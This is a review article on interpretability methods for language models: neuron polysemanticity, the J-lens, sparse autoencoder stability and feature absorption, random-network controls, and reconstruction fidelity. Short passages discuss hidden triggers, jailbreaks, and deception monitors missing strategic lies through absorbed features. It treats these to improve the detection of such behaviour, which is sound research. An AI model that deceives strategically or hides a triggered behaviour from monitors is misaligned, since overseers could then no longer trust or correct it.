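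The reply therefore depends on who reads the account. Cammarata wants AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale people could not manage. The DeepMind team also counts it as progress that agents can now carry out some investigations. With agents, the limits of human memory matter less. The birthday problem becomes manageable because the account can describe the lookup mechanism once, and an agent can retrieve individual dates when needed.

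People would then have to rely on an explanation too long for anyone to check in full. They could test samples of it, as Goodfire did with its neuron descriptions, but samples can miss rare errors.

### The argument from test data

Another objection about rare errors comes from testingthewaters, who argues that the value of Goodfire's neuron results depends on which texts the researchers used. Interpretability was originally meant, in part, to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A theory is powerful if it predicts what happens in new situations, but an explanation that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations, where it is most needed.

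Such failures barely show up in averages. If an explanation is badly wrong on one token in a million and raises the loss there by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. In a model with a loss of 2, the 2.9% rise that Goodfire's researchers accepted in their neuron test would be 0.058, which is 5,800 times as large.

testingthewaters proposes harder material:

- patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated environment whose next state it has to predict
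- nonsense made of random words
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- documents that developers emphasise in training, such as system prompts and statements of a model's intended character
- malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards.

A simple test for each would be whether the explanation reveals more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

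Decomposing the parameters partly addresses the worry that an explanation will fail on unusual inputs. The weights are the same on every input, so a faithful account of them should apply to a jailbreak as well as to a recipe. But in practice, these methods use ordinary text to decide how to divide the weights and which pieces are important. Goodfire's parameter decomposition searches for the most damaging ablations but not for unusual texts, so it might never give a separate subcomponent to a mechanism that matters only after a secret phrase.

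Agents could write unusual texts themselves, as Goodfire's agents already do to challenge neuron descriptions. The tests would then cover a wider range of texts, though an agent is unlikely to guess an arbitrary trigger.

The pragmatic approach has the same weakness. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might do well on a proxy task by catching only models that write something like "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception. They recommend regularly looking for ways a task differs from the real goal, but their evidence also comes from the cases that somebody thought to test.

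### Are the field's methods in crisis?

Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, has severely criticised the field's methods but doesn't accept that they are in crisis. In August 2024, when sparse autoencoders dominated the field, Potts wrote that their empirical successes didn't justify neglecting the alternatives. Potts has a stake in the argument because he helped create a rival method and a benchmark on which autoencoders did badly.

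The rival method swaps part of a model's activations between two inputs. For example, a model might answer 16 to "2 × (3 + 5)" and 9 to "3 × (2 + 1)". If researchers have correctly located where it stores the sum in brackets, copying the activations there from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 16 to 6, because the model now computes 2 × 3. Potts thinks such experiments often reveal real structure, but criticizes this method too, because a flexible enough search can find apparent structure even in a random network.

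Potts argues in defence that interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than people in any other area of AI because they are still working out their goals. Specialists in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, also faced reports that supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data, but they carried on without declaring a crisis. Potts considers the turn against autoencoders as irrational as the earlier enthusiasm, and compares it to giving up on carpentry after learning that jigsaws are good only for cutting curves.

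Potts is also ambivalent about DeepMind's change of course, because the field had given complete reverse-engineering only about four years and it might need 40 or even 400. But Potts agrees that smaller, earlier gains make more sense if the purpose is safety. Potts would like more benchmarks, so that an unfamiliar idea can get attention by doing well on one, but shares the worry that benchmarks encourage researchers to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones.

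## Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The case for helper networks depends on whether a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If it does, Cammarata accepts that researchers may have to separate the concepts in a second network first. If neurons mostly group related concepts, researchers can study the network directly.

As an example of arbitrary packing, suppose a layer with four neurons has to handle six concepts that rarely occur together. Four neurons form six different pairs, so each concept can have its own pair. Each neuron belongs to three pairs, and when active it adds the directions of all three concepts to the layer's output. If "Paris" activates neurons 1 and 2 and no other concept is present, the Paris direction receives a strength of 2, four other concepts receive 1, and the last receives 0. A later layer that ignores strengths up to 1 detects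 only Paris. But if Paris occurs together with the concept that uses neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active and all six concepts receive a strength of 2, so the later layer wrongly detects all six.

Every neuron in this layer responds to three unrelated concepts and writes three unrelated concepts. If a researcher switches off neuron 1 on a text about Paris, neuron 2 still writes Paris, but it writes two other concepts just as strongly, so neither neuron can be interpreted without the other. Superposition among neurons predicts such mixtures throughout a network. Cammarata's view predicts that most neurons have one main function and that any others grew out of it. Both views allow for some polysemantic neurons, so a few examples aren't enough to show which is right.

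### How the J-lens reads a neuron's output

Most of the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts comes from the texts that activate them. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. They re-examined three reasons why the field had given up on neurons: a neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, a model seems to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

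A neuron's writing weights, w, form a direction in the residual stream, but we can't tell what that direction means from the numbers alone. To translate it into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced a few months earlier in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026). The J-lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects which words the model is likely to produce, at that position or any later one.

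To build it, researchers calculate how much each number in the final stream changes when each number in the stream at layer ℓ changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. Averaging it over many positions in 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer, J_ℓ. The scores for a direction w are then

scores = W_U J_ℓ w

where W_U holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are a short list of words that w tends to promote. Averaging matters because a push might promote "John" in one prompt only because that prompt asks for a name. The average keeps the tendency that holds across texts.

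Suppose the stream has two numbers, w is (2, 1), and the directions for "car" and "John" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logit lens, an older method, compares w directly with the token directions, so "car" scores 2 and "John" scores 1. But if the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, J_ℓ turns w into (1, 2), and the J-lens correctly ranks "John" first.

The J-lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues found its word lists noisy and largely unreadable in roughly the first third of a model. They also found that most of the features a model represents lie outside the part of the stream that the J-lens can translate into words. Gradients from some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described a revised version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each cluster, and combines the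 matrices using learned weights. These weights mostly serve to discard the bad clusters.

### One neuron for two Johns

A researcher who looked only at inputs might call the Llama neuron that promotes "John" polysemantic, because it responds to both computer security (John the Ripper) and the Bible (the author of the fourth Gospel). Looking at the output as well would show that the neuron has the same function in both contexts, which is to help produce the word "John".

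This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds a negative multiple of w to the stream. Suppose the J-lens gives w a score of −0.5 for "John". An activation of −5.7 then raises the score of "John" by about 2.9, even though "John" would be near the bottom of the word list for w.

Whether this neuron represents one concept depends partly on what counts as a concept. It groups the program and the evangelist only because their names are spelled the same. That grouping helps the model predict the next token, but you could not tell from this neuron whether the model was representing the concept of hacking.

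### Two concepts at once, moving neurons and scattered facts

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence against the kind of packing in the four-neuron layer, where every neuron would do this on every input. Since w is fixed, a neuron can't write "John" on one text and "volcano" on another unless w combines the two or the neuron's activation changes sign.

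However, the test misses neurons that write one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because they never write both at once. The list of tokens could also miss an unrelated concept that has no word of its own. And because the J-lens averages over texts, it can hide cases where later layers use the same neuron output for different purposes. The 1% figure is therefore best read as applying only to outputs that the J-lens can express in words.

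Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that they keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. A direction that promotes "John" in layer 10, for example, should do roughly the same in layer 20. Researchers can therefore compare neurons in different layers without first translating between them. The agreement is only approximate, since otherwise the J-lens would have no advantage over the logit lens.

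Facts were spread across neurons, as earlier researchers had reported, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, whereas in the four-neuron layer a fact about Paris would also involve neurons for unrelated things. A model can, for instance, produce "Golden Gate" by combining a neuron for bridges with one for San Francisco, without having a neuron for that bridge. Each of those neurons can be understood alone, although neither stores the fact.

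### How many neurons one prediction needs

The Fellows study examined what neurons mean, while inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use the same MLP neurons for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, while the share needed falls by less than half, so the number needed still rises steeply. The other dense families followed the same pattern over narrower size ranges.

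| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts don't measure mixing. A large model might need 286,000 neurons because it spreads each concept over several neurons, or because it uses more concepts on each token and gives each its own neuron. The post's title, *LLMs are not already clean*, applies if "clean" means using few neurons.

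It also finds that neurons in experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when researchers test them on the tokens that the model sends to that expert. Suppose a neuron can respond to both months and fish. If its expert receives mainly dates, its strongest activations will all be on months, and it will seem to respond only to months.

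To separate the neurons' contribution from that of the sorting, inneratom-ai replaced the model's routing with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points. In two models with experts, the neurons looked almost as selective on these groups as on the tokens the model had sent them, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting. The neuron for months is still as easy to read in normal use, since it rarely receives tokens about fish. But selective neurons in experts are weak evidence about neurons in general.

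Goodfire's results may not have this problem. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, but inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check on that model. It did find that the model's sparsity depends on how researchers count neurons. Counting the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched, raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If researchers rank all the neurons together, 12% are enough for the same rise in loss.

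### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer stores features in superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers only well-trained networks at or near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features. Linsefors gives four reasons: superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do, the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits, and parameter decomposition found fewer MLP subcomponents than there are neurons.

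Whether noise causes errors depends on how many features are active at once. If 50 features with random directions are active at strength 1 in a stream of 768 numbers, their overlaps with each absent feature typically produce a false reading of about 0.26. With a threshold of 0.5, about 250 of 10,000 absent features would seem present. If superposition among the neurons added the same amount of noise again, the typical false reading would rise to 0.36 and about 830 absent features would seem present. With only 5 active features, there would be almost no false detections even with the extra noise. Trained networks can also arrange their feature directions to interfere less than random ones.

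The argument from noise is therefore plausible for crowded layers, but it can't rule out superposition among neurons. Elhage and colleagues had shown that small networks can compute the absolute values of sparse features in superposition.

The stream does need compression more than the neurons do. In Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model, a stream of 768 numbers has to carry the output of 12,288 neurons, along with information about 50,277 possible tokens. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also found harmful connections that pass through the stream without involving any neuron. But the neurons may still need some compression, because a model may well store more facts than it has neurons, and it would then have to share neurons between facts. It could do so without superposition if facts run through combinations of meaningful neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found.

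The claim that error correction isn't worth the neurons it uses has the least evidence. Neurons that clean up noise can't be used for anything else, so an elaborate correction scheme could use up the neurons that superposition frees. But simple corrections need few, if any, extra neurons. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned a negative offset that cut off small interference and required none.

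Linsefors's only direct measurement is the number of subcomponents. Parameter decomposition kept 9,972 subcomponents in use in the same model, fewer than the model has neurons, even though the count includes attention. The method had room for nearly four times as many, so it should have found more if the MLP layers performed many more computations than they have neurons. But the subcomponents it marks as important recover only about 12% of the pretraining compute, so it may have missed many rare computations, which are the ones that superposition would suit. A low count also doesn't show that neurons are readable, since neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

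*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports evidence against a clean split between stream and neurons. It used sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a property of the text from only a few neurons. In tests of more than 100 properties in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, early layers represented many features in superposition, using combinations of a few neurons. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to more abstract features of the context. Both sides may therefore be right about different layers. The Fellows study's evidence is weakest in the early layers, because the J-lens is least readable there, and those layers also show the strongest evidence for mixing.

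### Networks trained with few connections

Another way to study mixing is to train a network in which it is harder. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept from all of the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the values in each set of activations to be nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons.

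To test whether this made the models more readable, the team wrote 20 tasks that require choosing between two completions, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss. Switching off only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

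The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching mark.

To close a list in Python, the model must output either one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues could predict a flaw in this method from the circuit. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The prediction could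 have been wrong, so it is better evidence of understanding than circuit size is.

Even with so few connections, some neurons and channels had several meanings. When Gao and colleagues checked the parts of the quotation circuit on ordinary training text as well as on the task, only some parts kept a single meaning. They chose the three circuits they examined by hand because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

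Gao and colleagues count connections between neurons and individual numbers in the residual stream, so the 16-fold difference doesn't show that neurons in dense models mix concepts 16 times as much. In a dense model, those numbers are arbitrary coordinates, so even a neuron that reads a single clear concept normally needs a connection to nearly all of them. Forcing most weights to zero gives the coordinates a meaning, which makes the circuits smaller whether or not it also changes what the neurons detect.

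Finding interpretable mechanisms in a sparse model also doesn't show that a dense model contains the same ones. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two by training a sparse model alongside small networks, called bridges, that convert a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and bridges so that a computation could switch between the two models partway through and still closely match the dense model's predictions. They describe these results as preliminary. Making a sparse model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its interpretability. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as difficult.

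### Describing one weight at a time

If concepts are cleanly separated in a sparse model, even a single weight might have a purpose we can describe. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on MLP weights from four small models. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and found the places where its predictions changed most. A language model then proposed 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short program. A rule might pick out the numbers "200", "201" and "202", or verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

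To score a rule, the researchers measured how much of the damage from removing a weight they could undo by restoring it only where the rule applied. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply, which should undo almost nothing. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0040. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0005, which undoes 87.5% of the damage. Restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0032, which undoes 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.875 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applied would otherwise get a perfect score.

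When a language model proposes 100 rules, one will sometimes fit by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim retested each weight's best rule on new text. The strictest test used ten more samples and required the average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
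| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same design, so they offer the fairest comparison. Under the strictest test, the sparse one had about six times the other's share of describable weights. The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero, which do nothing. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. Most of the weights that remain after sparse training have no short rule that works reliably.

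The low figures for dense models are weak evidence about whether their neurons mix unrelated concepts. A weight that connects a neuron to one arbitrary coordinate of the stream is one component of a direction, so it could fail the test even if the neuron had a single clear function. Individual weights in dense models also tend to have tiny effects, which are hard to distinguish from noise. The study supports the view that sparse training makes individual parameters easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that neurons in dense models combine concepts arbitrarily.

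### A measurement that could settle it

Researchers disagree partly about which test counts. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several meanings that researchers give to "monosemantic", including that a unit activates on a coherent set of inputs and that it plays a single causal role. The neuron for the two Johns fails the first test but arguably passes the second. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, but the percentage it finds will help only if the researchers choose the criterion beforehand.

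A sharper test would take neurons that everyone agrees respond to more than one concept and examine how those concepts are related. The two views predict different results. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the directions of features that never occurred together interfered, because the interference did little harm. If real neurons mix concepts for that reason, two concepts that share a neuron should occur in the same documents no more often than random pairs do, and probably less often. If a neuron's range grows from one thing to related things, as Cammarata believes, many such pairs should occur together more often than chance would predict.

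Researchers could count how often concepts that share a neuron occur in the same document. They would not need to judge whether a mixture makes sense, which is the judgment hindsight distorts most. Suppose each of two concepts occurs in 1% of documents. By chance, both would occur in 1 document in 10,000. If pairs that share a neuron typically occurred together in 5 documents in 10,000, arbitrary packing would be hard to defend. If they occurred together in fewer than 1, recursive generalization would be doubtful. The pairs would have to come from randomly chosen neurons in every layer, in both dense models and models with experts. The count would be less decisive for concepts related only by form, such as cat faces and car fronts, in which Cammarata sees the same V shape, because things with the same shape need not appear together.

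It would also leave open whether a neuron's meaning depends on other neurons. Researchers could test this by replacing the activations of all the neurons in a layer at once with activations simulated from the neurons' descriptions. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and measured how much of the damage its simulated activations undid, but small errors in thousands of neurons could add up, or the missing information could lie in combinations of neurons. Repeating the full-layer test with an equal number of described transcoder features, and with random directions as a baseline, would show how much predictive performance each set of descriptions preserves.

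## Do the recovered parts belong to the network or to the method?

Researchers produce features and subcomponents by training a helper network or a decomposition to use few parts at a time, then ask a language model to name each part. A procedure that rewards sparse, nameable parts may produce them even if the original network does not use them. Researchers can identify neurons without this training, but the neurons' descriptions also come from a language model prompted to find a pattern.

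### Features from networks that have learned nothing

One way to test a method is to apply it to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model then used each description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text matched it.

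In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. To check that the test could fail, the team gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word such as "Paris" was repeated. The scores then fell almost to chance.

An autoencoder can find features even in a random network, because the network assigns each token its own random direction and its layers scramble those directions without making them all alike. Text is also sparse, since a passage contains only a few of the possible tokens, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve or even increase this sparsity. A feature that is active only on "Paris" is easy to describe, so it scores well even though the network has learned nothing about Paris.

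Trained networks did have more complex features than random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds to one token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, while features in random models stayed close to single tokens. The interpretability scores of trained and random networks also differed more in small models than in large ones. The experiment shows that a high interpretability score is no evidence that the network learned the feature, but given these differences, it doesn't show that the features of trained networks are illusions.

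In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model, mostly Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they froze the directions that the features write at their random starting values. In another, they froze the weights that read the features. In a "soft-frozen" version, the writing directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

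The soft-frozen autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on an editing test. That test might, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. But the soft-frozen directions are much less random than they sound, because they still have room to learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

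The fully frozen versions are a fairer control, and they did clearly worse on some tests. They explained 58–60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained autoencoder, and scored about 0.6 on editing. But frozen directions matched trained ones, at 0.70, on a test of whether a single feature could identify a topic, sentiment or language. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit almost any category by chance. This test therefore reveals little about what an autoencoder has learned, while reconstruction and editing are more informative.

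Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all among the most frequent, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts, and were crowded into few dimensions, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

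Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that autoencoder features separated concepts better than the neurons of the models they came from. This is evidence that autoencoders produce tidier units, as they are trained to do, but showing that the network uses those units requires a different comparison.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

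In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and a 5% threshold, about 50 will come out positive even if there is no real effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar false result from a randomly initialised version of BERT, an early language model. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes results like these. It doesn't remove effects that are well above chance but just as large in a random network as in a trained one, such as the interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues found. A better check is to compare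 the trained network with a random one put through the same analysis.

The position paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest

risk(e) = average over the questions of D(the network's answer, the answer given by e)

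where D measures how far apart two answers are. Suppose the question is what the model would predict after "The princess lost" if researchers switched off a certain part. The network's answer comes from running that experiment, and the explanation's answer comes from the explanation alone.

Several incompatible explanations may have the same risk, a problem that more data can't solve. The method then returns one of them for arbitrary reasons, such as its random starting point. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can reduce the number of ties, but the restriction is an assumption, not a finding. Research on features, subcomponents and neurons uses different restrictions, so a low error for one of them is not evidence against the others.

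Some researchers believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. According to the paper, they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Researchers who prefer to judge explanations by their usefulness, as Google DeepMind's team does, need a random baseline, because a practical test without one can also produce false positives. The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements, since such work aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

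### What changes when only the random seed changes

An autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If its features belong to the network, they should reappear when only the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations in the same order. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if their reading directions and their writing directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7.

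The autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia with 160 million parameters and 30% for Llama 3 with 8 billion. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder will therefore miss some meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

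The instability looks less serious in a larger study. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They compared features only by their writing directions, which is a looser standard. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

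The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation. Removing them also harmed the predictions less than removing the stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for the difference in frequency.

Many unstable features also described the same region of activation space in different ways. Suppose one run finds three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No feature in one run has a similarity above 0.67 to any feature in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so either can describe any point in it. In such a case only the region belongs to the network, because the choice of axes comes from the method.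 Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect in artificial data, but they don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

The stability test also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which interpretability scores failed to do. In autoencoders trained on a random version of GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although a language model could still describe many of the features well. Stability is therefore useful evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, but it isn't proof, because two runs of the same method can share the same bias.

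The stability of features depends heavily on settings that researchers choose. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. Researchers may not need many runs to find the unstable features, because statistics from a single run could be used to rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time.

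The parts that parameter decomposition recovers also vary with the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from a run with another seed. The average similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way and 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. The team doubts that a network has only one correct decomposition, since many may be equally faithful. If so, finding a subcomponent in one decomposition is weak evidence about the network, and claims about that subcomponent need support from experiments on the model.

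### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. The single San Francisco feature in a small dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponded to eleven features in the largest one, an example of feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for tokens that start with a lowercase "l". Such a split is often harmless, because a researcher can find both features and treat them as one.

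Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. Only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one close match in a decomposition with eight times the capacity. But subcomponents from different runs resemble one another less than transcoder features do, which alone would make multiple matches rarer. The better evidence that parameter decomposition avoids splitting is that the number of subcomponents in use hardly changes when more are available.

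Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues use the word "short" as an example. It involves two concepts, the word itself and the fact that it starts with S. Suppose each concept has its own direction of length 1 and the two directions are perpendicular. An autoencoder can represent both accurately, or it can add the "starts with S" direction to the feature for "short".

| Token | Features in an accurate dictionary | Total strength | Features after absorption | Total strength |
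|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most words that start with S | "starts with S" = 1 | 1 | "starts with S" = 1 | 1 |
| "short" | "starts with S" = 1, "short" = 1 | 2 | "short and starts with S" = 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower after absorption, so training favours a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short". The same happens if the penalty counts active features, since absorption needs only one active feature for "short" instead of the accurate dictionary's two. Training favours absorption whenever one concept always occurs with a more general one.

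Chanin and colleagues found this case in an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2. One feature was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

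Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, including hundreds of published ones, and larger and sparser dictionaries showed more of it. Absorption makes a feature unreliable as a detector. A feature used to monitor for deception might work on every example someone tried, yet miss one kind of lie because a more specific feature had replaced it there. An attribution graph for "short" would also omit the "starts with S" feature, even though the model uses that information.

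*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports average absorption rates of up to about 35%. It also notes that these rates compare features with probes, which researchers train to detect a concept they have chosen, and not with the model's own units. A dictionary can describe the model correctly even if its features don't match the concepts behind the data. Perhaps the model stores "short" and its first letter as one unit. The experiment on Gemma shows that the first-letter information in the "short" feature matters, but not that the model stores it separately.

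Newer designs reduce some of these problems. In the GPT-2 study, 3.8% of features were unstable in JumpReLU autoencoders, compared with 11.8% in TopK autoencoders that reconstructed the activations equally well, though JumpReLU had slightly more features active. The original design had under 1% unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling the features that recurred across runs, with no apparent loss in reconstruction quality. More training helped only up to a point, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

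Other designs address absorption and splitting. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one concept over several features. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy to avoid cases such as a feature for women's names that does not activate on "Lily" because another feature detects that name. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead penalises the autoencoder's weights to make its features more consistent across seeds. Reducing absorption would make features better detectors of the concepts that people test. But imposing a hierarchy may also add structure that the network lacks, so these designs need the random-network test as much as the older ones do.

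### How much of the model a reconstruction keeps

An explanation built from real parts can still leave out most of what the network does. Researchers usually check for this by putting the reconstruction back into the model and measuring the loss. Even a small increase in loss can mean that the reconstruction misses a lot, because a model's loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly later on.

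Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute lowers a model's loss by 0.3, and that deleting the activations would raise it by 8. The table shows the same reconstruction measured on two scales.

| Rise in loss | Share of the deletion damage avoided | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.6% | 79% |
| 0.15 | 98.1% | 32% |
| 0.30 | 96.3% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 92.5% | 1% |

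Every row looks good on the first scale because deletion is so destructive. The second scale shows how far back in training the reconstruction sets the model. A model learns common words and basic grammar early in training, and these account for most of the fall in loss. It later learns rarer knowledge and skills, each of which affects few tokens, so a reconstruction can lose much of this while the average loss barely rises.

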